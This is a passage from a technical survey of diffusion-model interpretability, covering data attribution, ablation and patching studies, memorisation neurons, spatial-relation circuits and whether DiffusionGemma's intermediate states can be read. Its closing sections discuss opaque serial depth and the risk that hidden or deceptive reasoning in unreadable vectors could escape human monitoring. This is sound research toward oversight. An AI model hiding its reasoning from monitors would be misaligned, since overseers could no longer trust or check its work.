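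To test the scores, they trained models on 100 random halves of the training set. The sum of the scores of the images in each half predicts how well a model trained on that half will do on the chosen measurement. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual results. TRAK's scores were predictive throughout the run. On CIFAR-10, ranking training images by pixel similarity did about as well at the start of the run, but not throughout.

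They also removed the 200, 500 or 1,000 highest-scoring training images for a state at step 400, retrained the model, and used the new model only from step 400 to step 300. Removing these images changed the distribution of finished pictures more than removing the images that looked most similar. In another test, they used retrained models to generate whole pictures from the original starting noise, and removing the images TRAK chose again had a large effect. This comparison is possible only because models trained on the same data tend to turn the same noise into similar pictures.

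### Better scores from an unjustified formula

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, discovered by accident that a formula with no theoretical justification works better. TRAK uses the gradient of the training loss, ‖ε − ε_θ‖². Their version, D-TRAK, uses the gradient of ‖ε_θ‖², the squared size of the predicted noise, regardless of whether the prediction is correct. The table shows the LDS for generated pictures, where 1 would be a perfect ranking:

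| Training images | Step scores, averaged | TRAK | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, all classes | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| ArtBench-2 (paintings) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| ArtBench-5 (paintings) | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The first column adapts Georgiev and colleagues' scores by averaging them over the run, as *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) also does. Zheng and colleagues expected this average to do badly because Georgiev and colleagues designed the scores for noisy states rather than finished pictures.

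D-TRAK also did better than TRAK on a test that does not use the LDS, in which Zheng and colleagues removed the 1,000 training images that scored highest under each method and retrained the model. For two-class CIFAR-10, the median similarity between pictures generated before and after retraining fell to 0.88 with D-TRAK's choices and 0.94 with TRAK's, where 1 means the same content.

They then tried a range of formulas that blend the two gradients in different proportions, and TRAK's formula came out worst of all. The gradient of the training loss is

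2(ε_θ − ε) · ∇ε_θ

It multiplies ∇ε_θ, the sensitivity of the network's output to its weights, by the network's current error. Zheng and colleagues suspect that D-TRAK preserves more of the information in ∇ε_θ. In a well-trained network, much of the remaining error is unpredictable noise, which may drown out the useful part. This would fit their finding that TRAK did better with a version of the network saved before the end of training, but they have no full explanation.

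A score can therefore predict the effect of removing data without being a good estimate of the quantity in its derivation. TRAK's derivation seemed to offer a reason to trust its scores in untested cases. The only evidence for D-TRAK's scores comes from tests on small models and large groups of images. Scores with a rank correlation of 0.26 are useful for finding images worth a closer look, but they are a poor basis for dividing payments among artists, one of the uses Zheng and colleagues have in mind.

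The theory may also have failed because earlier methods approximated it badly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that the usual substitute for the Hessian is exact only under an implausibly strict condition on the loss. Their substitute requires only that the network's output be at least locally linear in its weights. They report better results than earlier methods on both the LDS and retraining tests, without tuning for each case.

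### Pictures that survive the loss of their sources

All these methods define a training image's contribution by what would happen without it, which can give strange results when images are redundant. If a model learns what a horse looks like from a thousand photographs, removing any one changes almost nothing, so each gets a score near zero even though together they are responsible for the horses it generates. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' two face generators are an extreme case, since they produced nearly identical faces after training on entirely different photographs. An artist whose works have low scores may still have contributed to what the model learned.

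Flow models offer a different kind of attribution. On a straight path, the ideal x̂0 is an explicit average of the training images, in which image x_i has a weight proportional to

exp(−‖x_t − (1 − t)x_i‖² / (2t²))

In the two-position example, a state of 0.5 at t = 0.8 gives the right-hand image 58% of the weight. These shares are exact for the ideal denoiser, and computing them requires no gradients or retraining. But the ideal denoiser can only copy training images, so its shares may not apply to a trained network that produces new ones.

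*Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) tests a closed-form method that is available only for straight paths, and attributes samples to clusters of training images rather than single images. The method worked much better for a model whose latent space came from the image-recognition network DINOv2. The researchers note that flow models are so stable that their output changes only when a lot of training data is removed, which may be partly why different attribution methods scored about the same.

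The rankings also varied between models that differed only in their training seed. The researchers argue that the method isn't necessarily at fault, because two networks trained on the same images may depend on them differently. Averaging over many networks, as Georgiev and colleagues did with 100 for CIFAR-10, gives a steadier ranking, but one that describes what the training set usually produces rather than the particular network that made the picture.

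## Locating the responsible components: ablation, patching and circuits

Attribution methods estimate what would happen if a word or a training image were missing. Researchers can often see the effect of a network component directly by changing it, letting the run continue and looking at the picture. Ablation switches a component off, for example by setting its output to zero. Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from another run. Researchers call a group of components a circuit if they can establish what the components do and how they are connected.

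### Choosing a step, a part and a replacement

A denoiser runs many times per picture, so an experimenter has to choose when to intervene as well as where. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) divides Stable Diffusion's U-Net into 70 layers. With 50 denoising steps, testing each layer at each step separately would take 3,500 runs per prompt. Basu and colleagues instead change the same layer at every step of a run, which takes only 70 runs per prompt but doesn't show when the layer matters.

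Changing a component at one sampling step affects all later steps. In a flow model with 50 equal steps, a change in the predicted velocity alters the next state by only 2% of that amount. But the denoiser then runs on the altered state, so every component's activations can change at later steps, even in layers before the altered one. The finished picture therefore reflects both the component's own effect and the rest of the network's response to it. To isolate the component's own effect, a researcher can stop after one denoiser call and compare the predictions with and without the change.

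An ablation's effect on the picture also depends on the step, regardless of what the component does. As Wang and Vastola's theory predicts, early disturbances along broad patterns grow over the run, while late ones reach the picture almost unchanged. So an ablation that disturbs the prediction equally at every step can make a component look most important at the start. Random disturbances of the same size would show how much of this difference between steps comes from the sampler.

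Guidance also requires choosing which model calls to change, because it amplifies a change made only in the call with the prompt but leaves an identical change in both calls at its original size.

The replacement value determines what the experiment tests. Setting a component's output to zero removes everything it contributes. Replacing the output with its average over many pictures removes only what is specific to the current picture. Patching in the activation from a run with a different prompt tests whether the component carries the difference between the two prompts. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) presents a software toolkit that requires the experimenter to specify the kind of change, its strength, its location and its schedule over the generation steps. This makes it easier to tell whether two studies ran the same test.

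### Where a model keeps its knowledge of Van Gogh

Basu and colleagues wanted to know where Stable Diffusion stores what it knows about objects, styles, colours and actions. They adapted causal tracing, a method that other researchers had used to locate facts in language models. It compares three runs:

1. A clean run uses an ordinary prompt, such as one that asks for a house in the style of Van Gogh.
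2. A corrupted run adds random noise to the vector for "Van Gogh", and the style disappears.
3. A restored run repeats the corrupted one but copies one layer's activations from the clean run at every step.

Basu and colleagues call the layer causal if the style returns. They use CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, to judge whether it has.

In the U-Net, many layers could restore an attribute, and which layers did so depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. A cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restored only actions. Most cross-attention layers restored little, although they are the only route by which the prompt enters the U-Net. In the prompt encoder, by contrast, only the first self-attention layer worked, and only at the last word of the subject's name.

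Basu and colleagues edited the model by changing a single weight matrix in that one place, which takes less than a second. They could make the model treat an artist's name as a neutral phrase or update an outdated fact. After they updated who the president of the United States is, the pictures' CLIP score for the old president fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The same edit in other layers of the encoder didn't work.

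This shows that the location is useful for editing, but not that the model's knowledge of Van Gogh is stored there. The layer processes the name before anything else, so an edit there can redirect the name without affecting whatever the U-Net uses to generate swirling skies.

The U-Net results are harder to interpret, because a layer's activations contain part of the emerging picture as well as information about the prompt. If the copied activations come from the clean run's states, copying them at every step could bring back the style even if the layer stores nothing about it. In another test that fits this explanation, Basu and colleagues corrupted the vectors for the whole prompt, and restoring certain layers still brought back something close to the original picture.

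### Why the method failed on newer models

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on newer models. No single place in the prompt encoder restored the attribute in SDXL or in DeepFloyd, another image generator. In the U-Net, only about 5% of SDXL's layers restored it, and DeepFloyd had no strong candidates.

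The models' text encoders may explain why. SDXL has two, so restoring a layer in one leaves the other corrupted. DeepFloyd uses T5, a language model in which every word can take in information from every other. Information about the subject therefore spreads to other words, and restoring one position recovers only part of it.

Basu and colleagues' new method, LocoGen, changes the prompt in a few layers instead of repairing a damaged run. Most cross-attention layers receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while a few neighbouring ones receive a version without the artist. The method tries every group of neighbouring layers of a given size and looks for the smallest group that removes the style. For facts, it looks for the group that best introduces the new fact. The table shows the first layer of each group it found:

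| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL (70 cross-attention layers) | 45 | 15 | 45 |

In SDXL, intervening on three layers was enough to change style, and five were enough for objects. Five people compared pictures made with and without the intervention and confirmed in 93% of cases that the attribute had changed. In DeepFloyd, the location depended on the prompt, even among facts. The British monarch could be changed from layer 6 and the US president from layer 12.

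The two studies seem to disagree about cross-attention, but they test different things. Restoring a component in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to bring the style back, while replacing it in a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Suppose a style appears only when several layers receive the artist's name. Restoring one of those layers won't bring the style back, but changing a few of them will remove it. If any one of the layers were enough, restoring one would bring the style back, and changing only some of them would not remove it.

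Another advantage of LocoGen is that both prompts are ordinary text, so each layer receives a familiar kind of input. But it can only find places where text enters the U-Net, and the layers that turn "Van Gogh" into brushstrokes may be elsewhere.

The best place to add an attribute may depend on the picture. Prakash and colleagues trained small edits to SDXL Turbo's cross-attention activations that add spectacles to a picture. The edit worked in the downsampling half of the U-Net for a picture of Simba, but worked best in the upsampling half for Jack Sparrow. These are only two examples, but they suggest caution about claiming that a single layer controls spectacles.

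### Memorised images and the neurons that trigger them

Some prompts make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce a training image almost exactly, whatever the starting noise. *Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) traced this to individual neurons in the layers that compute the value vectors for cross-attention, where a neuron is one of the numbers in a vector. These vectors depend only on the prompt, which stays the same throughout the run, so each neuron has the same activation at every step.

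NeMo looks for neurons that respond unusually strongly to a memorised prompt and sets them to zero until the copying stops. It can measure copying from the first denoising step alone because, for a memorised prompt, the denoiser's first predictions from different starting noises are unusually alike once the noise has been subtracted. NeMo then switches the neurons back on, first a layer at a time and then one by one, and leaves off only those that would bring the copying back.

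For images that the model copies exactly, a median of four neurons remained, and for 28 prompts only one did. Switching these neurons off reduced the pictures' similarity to the training images from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. Two neurons, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the prompts that produced exact copies. Where the model copies only part of an image, such as its background, the median was 21 neurons.

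Hintersdorf and colleagues say in their abstract that single neurons are often "responsible for memorizing particular training samples". Elsewhere they explain more carefully that the neurons trigger the copying while other parts of the U-Net carry it out. The neurons' outputs are just a few numbers that depend only on the text, so they could hardly contain a whole photograph.

Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Dori*, tested whether removing the neurons removes the image. They kept the pruned model fixed and used gradients to adjust the text vectors until the model drew the memorised image again. They also tested Wanda, a pruning method that removes individual weights from other layers. The table shows the share of images that the model reproduced in at least one of ten attempts:

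| Model and images | Original prompt | Adjusted text vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised images, no pruning | 98% | – |
| Memorised images, after NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Memorised images, after Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Other training images, no pruning | 0% | 0% |

The last row matters because text vectors can make the model draw almost any image if they are adjusted enough. Kowalczuk and colleagues allowed 50 rounds of adjustment, whereas reliably forcing an image the model had not memorised took more than 500. So the pruned models still contained the memorised images, and pruning had only blocked the usual way of reaching them.

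They go further and argue that memorisation isn't local at all. They started from 100 random sets of text vectors and could adjust all of them to produce the same memorised image. The activations in these runs differed about as much as those for prompts that produce different images. The two pruning methods also chose different weights depending on the starting text vectors.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks because value vectors are computed directly from the text vectors. Different text vectors therefore produce different activations there, even if all the runs later depend on the same few components. Kowalczuk and colleagues found similar differences in the other U-Net layers, which is better evidence. But they measured the total distance between activations, and two activations can be far apart while sharing one small part that matters. They also suggest that many triggers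 may work because they lead to the same internal state, in which case there could still be a common location further along.

The most practical result came from training the whole model to produce varied alternatives whenever it received one of the adjusted text vectors, which reduced the reproduction rate to 2%. Training only small additions to the weights failed. These results fit the view that memorisation is spread out, but changing every weight could also remove something stored in one place. A more direct test would be to look for activations that all 100 runs share and remove only those.

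### How an intervention can mislead

An ablation can cause damage that has little to do with the component's normal role. Suppose an attention head adds 5 to one activation for every picture, and a later layer relies on that. Setting the head's output to zero gives the later layer a value it has never received, which may ruin the picture. But the head carried no information about this particular picture, so replacing its output with the average would have changed nothing. Very strong edits carry a similar risk, as when researchers amplified sparse features to move objects.

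A subtler problem arises when researchers patch only one direction in an activation instead of the whole activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described it for language models in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* To see how it works, suppose a layer has three numbers and the rest of the network computes colour from them as

colour = 2 × (second number) + (third number)

The activation is (1, 0, 1) for a red bicycle and (−1, 0, −1) for a blue one. Only the third number determines the output colour, which is 1 or −1. The first number also varies with colour, but nothing uses it, and the second has no effect here because it is always 0, although it could change the colour if it varied.

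Now a researcher patches the direction (1, 1, 0) from the blue run into the red run. Along this direction, the red activation is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the blue one is (−0.5, −0.5, 0), so the patch subtracts 1 from each of the first two numbers. The patched activation is (0, −1, 1), so the colour is 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1 and the bicycle turns blue.

The patch changed the colour by using the difference in the unused first number to activate a dormant pathway through the second. It never touched the number that controls colour in ordinary runs, so the researcher could mistake the patched direction for the one that does. Patching the first and second numbers separately would reveal the problem, because neither patch alone would have any effect. Replacing the whole activation avoids it, because (−1, 0, −1) is a combination that the network really produces. The warning applies to any method that edits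 a chosen direction, including probe-guided edits, but much less to swaps of entire layers, like those in the video experiments.

An ablation can also understate a component's importance. If two heads supply the same information, removing either one may change nothing, and a researcher might conclude that neither matters. NeMo reduces this risk by switching off many neurons together before testing them individually. But when neurons duplicate one another, the set of neurons it ends up with can depend on the order of the tests.

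Diffusion models have another way to compensate for an ablation, because the whole network runs again at the next step. If a researcher switches off a head only at step 10, it can do the same work at step 11, and the finished picture may look normal unless the state has already settled. Ablating the head at every step prevents this, but it moves the states further from those of an ordinary run.

### A circuit paper that is hard to check

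To identify a circuit, researchers have to test individual components as well as describe them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models*, Roy (2025) reports eight attention heads with distinct functions, such as edge detection and texture analysis, in a model trained on small pictures of faces. Roy infers these functions mainly from how spread out each head's attention is and when the head is most active, but focused attention doesn't show that a head detects edges.

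The ablations don't fill this gap, because they remove whole groups of layers. Roy acknowledges that linking the heads' properties to their importance would require ablating individual heads. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The effects of ablation range from 25.6% to 128.3% in the abstract but from 23.5% to 153.8% in the results, and the texture head has an entropy of 4.16 in one place and 3.09 in another. Roy offers the code only on request, so readers can't easily check which figures are correct.

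The headline comparison is also unreliable. Roy claims in the abstract that there are "fundamental algorithmic differences" between processing synthetic and real faces, but the ratio of the two complexity scores over five training runs was 1.01 ± 0.11, which is consistent with no difference. Roy also writes that Stable Diffusion lacks explicit self-attention, but Chen and colleagues' probes read from its self-attention layers. The finding that removing the middle layers harms the prediction most is plausible, but the paper is not a sound basis for claims about what particular heads do.

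### How a small model places one shape above another

Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, give the fullest account so far of a circuit in an image generator, and their code and data are public. They trained small diffusion transformers to draw two shapes on a grey background from captions such as "red square is above and to the left of blue circle". The shapes are two different ones from circle, square and triangle, one red and one blue. The captions use eight spatial relations, and a simple program can check whether a picture matches its caption.

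The clearest circuit appeared in a model with a deliberately simple prompt encoder, which gives each word a fixed random vector and adds a code for its position in the caption. The vector for "square" contains no information about the other words, so the transformer has to compute the spatial relation itself. Without the position codes, relation accuracy dropped to about 21%, because "square above circle" and "circle above square" then contain the same vectors.

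The largest model has 12 layers with 12 heads each. To find the heads that matter, Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each head connects the image patches of an object with a given kind of word, averaged over the steps. One head, L2H8 (layer 2, head 8), stood out for connecting the first object's patches with the relation words. It is active from the first step, when the image is still pure noise, so it can't be responding to the object.

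It responds to the position of each patch instead. A transformer adds a fixed code p_i to patch i to mark where it is in the picture. If r is the vector for a relation word, L2H8's match between the patch and the word is approximately

(W_Q p_i) · (W_K r)

where W_Q and W_K are learned matrices. For "above", this value is highest at the top of the picture and decreases smoothly towards the bottom. For "below and to the right", the pattern is the sum of those for "below" and "right". The head then adds a vector to the patches it selects, which works as a tag for where the first object belongs.

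Another head, L4H3, transfers information about the word "square" to these patches, where the square will appear. It is most active in steps 4 to 8 of 14. Wang and colleagues tested the link between the heads by giving L4H3 either position codes alone or position codes plus L2H8's tag. With the tag, the marked patches attended to "square", but without it they showed no clear pattern.

Wang and colleagues then used ablation to test whether ordinary runs depend on these heads. Removing L2H8's contribution from the relation words lowered relation accuracy from 67% to 33%. Removing L4H3's contribution from the shape words lowered shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. Removing other heads' contributions had little effect.

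The drop to 33% is larger than it sounds. Wang and colleagues' main figures use a lenient criterion, under which "above" requires only that the first object's centre be more than 8 pixels higher. Two shapes placed at random would meet such criteria about 30% of the time, averaged over the eight relations. By that measure, the model without L2H8 has almost no control over placement. (The 67% starting point is well below the 84% that the model reached in a broader evaluation, so the ablation figures are comparable only with each other.)

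The evidence that L4H3 is the source of the shape is weaker. Most shapes were still correct without it, so other heads must supply some of the information. The test of the link between L2H8 and L4H3 also took place outside an ordinary run and skipped the layers between them. A stronger test would remove L2H8's tag only from L4H3's input during generation and check whether the square still appears in the right place.

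Even so, this account comes much closer to a mechanistic explanation than a list of important layers does. It identifies two components, what each contributes and how they are connected, and it predicts what happens when one is missing. Similar relation heads appeared in two smaller models but not in the smallest, which could hardly do the task. The account still has gaps. Several heads seem to be involved in placing the second object, and Wang and colleagues don't trace how the information in L4H3's output becomes the outline of a square.

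### A different circuit for the same task

When Wang and colleagues used T5 as the prompt encoder, the model did almost as well but solved the task differently. Preventing the image patches from attending to the relation words had little effect, but hiding the word for the second shape reduced shape, colour-matching and relation accuracy by 50%. T5 had already mixed the relation into the vector for that word, so the transformer could get most of the information it needed from that vector.

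They isolated the relation within this vector by comparing many captions, and found a head, L3H7, that turns it into a gradient across the picture. They then edited the vector directly, subtracting the part for "lower left" and adding three times the part for "lower right". The objects moved accordingly and kept their shapes and colours, so the vector can control placement, though only with an amplified edit. The edit doesn't test L3H7 itself, which would require ablating the head.

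With CLIP's text encoder, the model again relied mainly on the word for the second shape. Two heads in the first layer produced the gradients. Removing either one worsened the layout, and removing both left the relations close to random, so ablating only one head at a time would have underestimated their effect. Shape and colour also got somewhat worse, so this circuit is less cleanly separated than the one with random word vectors.

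The difference between the circuits shows up when the caption changes slightly. Training captions had the form "square is above circle", and the table shows relation accuracy when Wang and colleagues added "the" before the second shape:

| Prompt encoder | Training wording | With "the" added |
|---|---|---|
| Random word vectors | 84% | 86% |
| T5 | 81% | 50% |
| CLIP | 76% | 78% |

The T5 circuit explains the failure. Adding "the" changes T5's vector for the following word, and part of that change happens to resemble a change of relation. L3H7 then produces a distorted gradient. On average, the first object ended up 34 pixels to the left of the second in a 128-pixel-wide image, although the average over all the relations should be about zero. With random word vectors, adding "the" affects other words' vectors only by shifting the words' positions.

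Two of these models do the same task about equally well on familiar captions, but they use different components and fail in different circumstances. This is an example of the underdetermination that makes trajectories hard to interpret.

The result applies only partly to real image generators. The clean two-head circuit depends on random word vectors, whereas practical systems use encoders such as T5 and CLIP. Wang and colleagues also examined PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained generator with a similar transformer. It was poor at spatial relations, and only 8 of 30 object pairs gave meaningful accuracy. For "A dog is on the left of a human", hiding words one at a time suggested that the relation word carried most of the spatial information and the nouns carried some.

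Wang and colleagues searched PixArt-Sigma's weights and found three heads whose matches with the text form gradients across the picture that could guide placement. They did not ablate these heads, so the heads are candidates rather than an established circuit. The search also relies on explicit position codes, which U-Nets such as SDXL's lack. A test would be to generate a dog on the left and on the right from the same starting noise, then swap only these heads' outputs between the two runs. If the heads control placement, the dog should change sides, and swapping the outputs of the same number of other heads should not move it.

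## Text diffusion models, whose intermediate states are words

A text diffusion model seems easier to follow than an image model because its states are mostly words. People can largely read the states of DiffusionGemma, the most closely studied example, but how one state leads to the next is often unclear.

### How DiffusionGemma refines a block of text

DiffusionGemma writes in blocks of 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the developers started with Gemma 4 26B A4B, an ordinary language model, and trained it further to repair damaged text. For each training example, a program picks a noise level t, then gives each token a probability t of being replaced with a random one from the vocabulary. The model learns to predict the original tokens.

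Generation starts from 256 random tokens. Each step works as follows:

1. The model reads the prompt, any finished blocks and the whole current block. At each position, it gives a probability to every one of about 262,000 tokens.
2. The sampler draws one token per position from these probabilities.
3. It ranks the positions by entropy, which is near zero where one token has almost all the probability. Starting with the most certain position, it keeps tokens until their entropies add up to more than 0.1.
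4. It replaces all the other tokens with new random ones.

The entropy limit prevents the sampler from combining tokens that don't belong together. Suppose only two positions are still open, and "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely to fill them. If the sampler drew the two tokens independently, it would produce "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Each position has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the sampler keeps only one of the two tokens, such as "New", and the next step can fill in "York".

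The sampler reselects tokens at every step, so it can drop one it kept earlier. It stops when the average entropy is below 0.005 and the most likely tokens have stayed the same for two steps in a row. This takes about 12 steps on average, and 48 at most. The block is then fixed, and the model starts on the next one.

The vector that the model passes on alongside the token at each position is a blend of the candidate tokens:

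s = Σ_v p(v) · e_v

Here p(v) is the probability of token v at that position, and e_v is the model's vector for that token. If "cat" has a probability of 60% and "dog" 30%, the next step receives a vector that is mostly "cat" with some "dog" mixed in, even if the sampler has put a random token in that position. The vectors can therefore carry information about candidate tokens that never appear in the text.

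### Measuring computation that nobody can read

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define opaque serial depth exactly in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a model's computation into simple operations on at most two numbers, such as additions, and mark the points where people can read the result. The depth is the length of the longest path that avoids these points, in the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that performs the same computation. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so researchers calculate an upper bound from a circuit they know.

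Operations that can run in parallel do not add depth. Adding four numbers takes two levels, one to add each pair and one to add the two sums, and adding 1,024 numbers takes ten. A small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output has a depth of at most nine.

An ordinary language model produces a readable token after every pass through the network, so its opaque serial depth is that of a single pass. For DiffusionGemma, Engels and colleagues calculated the depth with readable and with unreadable states between steps, for a context of 256,000 tokens:

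| Model | Upper bound on depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, readable states | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable states | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row assumes all 48 steps. With the usual 12 to 16, the figure would be about a third as large. The software also counts a sorting operation that only speeds up the computation, so the exact ratios matter less than the gap between the last two rows. That gap comes entirely from the label "readable", because the model does the same computation in each step either way.

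Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether the label applies to a state. Researchers can test whether the state alone lets them answer questions about the model's reasoning. Or they can examine how training shaped the state, since a state the model learned to produce by imitating human writing probably means what it appears to mean.

The two approaches can give different answers for DiffusionGemma. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) judges states by how they were trained. It counts a state as readable only if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, and nobody has since widened the range of possible outputs or changed what kind of data they represent. LLaDA and Dream, two text diffusion models that pass only tokens and blanks between steps, meet this standard and have a low opaque serial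 depth. DiffusionGemma does not meet it, because its vectors are not something people write. A developer can apply this rule before training a model, but experiments on the finished model cannot change the result.

### Cutting the vectors down to a few words

Engels and colleagues relied on experiments instead. At every step and position, they kept only the most likely candidates and spread the remaining probability evenly over all other tokens before computing the vector. If they keep only "cat" at 60% and "dog" at 30%, the next step receives no information about how the model divided the other 10%. Keeping the top eight candidates, or only those above 3%, was enough to match the unmodified model on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks.

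The model therefore does not need the discarded details to do well on these benchmarks. But the scores are averages, so the details may still matter for particular problems. Engels and colleagues list the search for such problems as an open question.

They then checked whether the surviving candidates made sense. Using 800 prompts people had written for chatbots, they compared the candidates at each of 48 steps with the finished text. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of the candidates above 3% matched or resembled the final token at the same position or within ten places of it. The top-eight rule left many more candidates unexplained, especially late in a run. By then one token has nearly all the probability and the other seven are probably noise, but Engels and colleagues could not rule out that those seven carry hidden reasoning.

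The matching rule is loose because a candidate only has to be among the 50 tokens closest in meaning to a final token, as measured by the vectors of a related model. Across 21 positions, about a thousand tokens could count as matches, and commas and words such as "the" would often match by chance. Comparing the candidates with the finished text of a different answer would show how often this happens.

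However, unmatched candidates may still be readable. In *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, a summary of their work, Engels and colleagues suggest that some may be intermediate results or guesses at a different wording.

They nevertheless call their argument for readability "not airtight". Even an ordinary language model's written reasoning can misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Engels and colleagues consider the risk higher for words extracted from vectors, because a reader could mistake deceptive or hidden reasoning for harmless guesses. They also warn that the result may depend on how DiffusionGemma was trained, and that extensive training on final outcomes alone could make later models harder to read. Sheffield and colleagues consider such research worthwhile, but they doubt that it can fully replace reasoning written in words and expect it to become less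 effective as models grow.

A follow-up on the Alignment Forum, *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, went further and kept only the most likely token. With the normal sampler, the model often got stuck repeating one token and never reached an answer. Accuracy largely recovered with a gentler sampler, which used up to 96 steps, a higher temperature (more randomness in the draws) and an entropy limit of 0.02. The researchers conclude that most of the damage came from the sampler rather than the loss of information.

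However, the gentler sampler also keeps fewer tokens at a time, so the model can use the text itself to make neighbouring tokens fit together. So DiffusionGemma can work without the blends if it takes more steps, but it may still use them at its normal speed.

### Watching answers change

The process that connects the states may be hard to interpret even if every state is readable. Engels and colleagues examined individual runs with a display of the most likely tokens at each position and step. This display corresponds to the pictures of x̂0 from an image model, but has the advantage of listing the candidates with their probabilities, whereas an image prediction blends the possible pictures into one.

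The list covers one position at a time, though, so it does not show which candidates belong together. In the earlier example, "New", "Los", "York" and "Angeles" each have a probability of 50%. The list would look the same if all four combinations, including "New Angeles", were equally likely.

In one run, Engels and colleagues asked how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told the model to give the answer before the reasoning. At step 4, the most likely answer was 9. Over the next three steps, the model filled in the reasoning, including the square roots of the two limits, and the answer changed to 8 with much higher confidence. An ordinary language model could not do this. (The correction seems to depend on whether 400 itself counts. The squares of 20 to 28 make nine, and leaving out 400 makes eight.)

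They observed that the answer changed as the reasoning took shape, and inferred that the reasoning caused the change. To test this, they could have altered the numbers in the reasoning at step 5 and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. In other runs, the model kept a wrong answer even after the reasoning was in place, often because a correction would have moved all the later tokens.

The same run also showed two versions of the text at once. Before settling on 9, the model gave a high probability to a two-digit answer, most likely 12. The extra digit takes up another token, so everything after it moves one place to the right. At step 3, the predictions were a roughly equal mixture of the shifted and unshifted texts. By step 4, the model had settled on the single-digit version.

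Engels and colleagues compare this to beam search, a method that keeps several candidate texts and gradually discards the weaker ones. But a mixture does not require a search, and the same is true of the faint routes in video mazes. Engels and colleagues point out that their example shows uncertainty only about spacing. They suspected that the model might hold two texts with different meanings at once, but found no convincing case.

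Another task asked for a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci sequence. The model also had to replace any 3 in the units place with the word "Gold". This is difficult because later terms depend on the digit being replaced. In some runs, DiffusionGemma first produced the 3, filled in the following terms, and replaced the 3 with "Gold" once those terms had settled, so the 3 was visible only in the intermediate states.

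Engels and colleagues call the 3 "causally necessary" for the later terms, but their evidence is the order of events on the display. The model might have worked out the later terms within a single pass and shown the 3 only because it had not yet applied the replacement rule. Changing the 3 to a 5 as soon as it appeared would help decide between these explanations. If the model uses the visible digit, the next terms should change to match.

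When the model seems to plan the length of its answer, it may only be predicting how long such answers usually are, much as an image model's first prediction resembles the average of its training pictures. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, the model predicted after one step that the text would end by about position 55, and the finished answer had 50 tokens. At that step the block is random and the vectors are zero, so any useful information about the length must come from the prompt.

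### Changing the candidates and the reasoning

The follow-up on the Alignment Forum tested some of these ideas by intervention. In one task, the model had to choose a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet, so it typically answered "G, J". Partway through a run, the researchers gave H some extra probability in the first position, while keeping G the most likely letter. One step later, the second letter changed from J to K, three places after H. When they gave extra probability to other letters, the effect again appeared mainly at the letter three places later.

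This shows that the model can compute with a candidate that is not its leading choice. When the researchers added several letters at once, all the matching answers became more likely together, more often than chance would predict. They suggest that the model could represent letters as points on a circle. Moving three places would then be a rotation, and rotating a blend of letters gives the blend of the rotated letters, so the model would not need a separate calculation for each one. The same test found no significant effect for multiplication or absolute values, so this kind of parallel computation may be limited to simple operations.

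The researchers had supplied the extra letters themselves, so they also looked for a case in which the model used a secondary candidate without help. They asked for a sentence whose words read the same in reverse order. For the first few steps, the block read "All leaves fall when leaves fall all", which doesn't meet that requirement. Meanwhile, the probability of "All for one and one for all", which does, grew from almost zero until that sentence replaced the first. The researchers could prevent the change by removing the second sentence's words from the candidates partway through.

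This is a better candidate than the square-number example for two meanings held at once. The removal provides causal evidence, but it may not show that the vectors mattered. If removing the words from the candidates also stopped the sampler from drawing them, the second sentence would not have appeared even if the vectors played no part. Removing the words only from the vectors would separate the two effects.

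In a third experiment, the researchers tested whether answers depend on the written reasoning. They replaced part of the reasoning with random tokens, kept those tokens in place at every step, and counted how often the answer changed. Answers to hard problems changed more often than answers to easy ones, and in ordinary runs they also settled later. Answers that rarely changed had usually settled before their reasoning did, while answers to harder problems tended to settle after it.

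So the reasoning for an easy problem may be an afterthought, even if it comes before the answer in the finished text. This can also happen in ordinary language models, but they write text in the order it appears. In DiffusionGemma, a sentence's position reveals little about when the model produced it. The intermediate steps provide a clue, because they show whether the answer settled before the reasoning.

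### The order in which tokens settle

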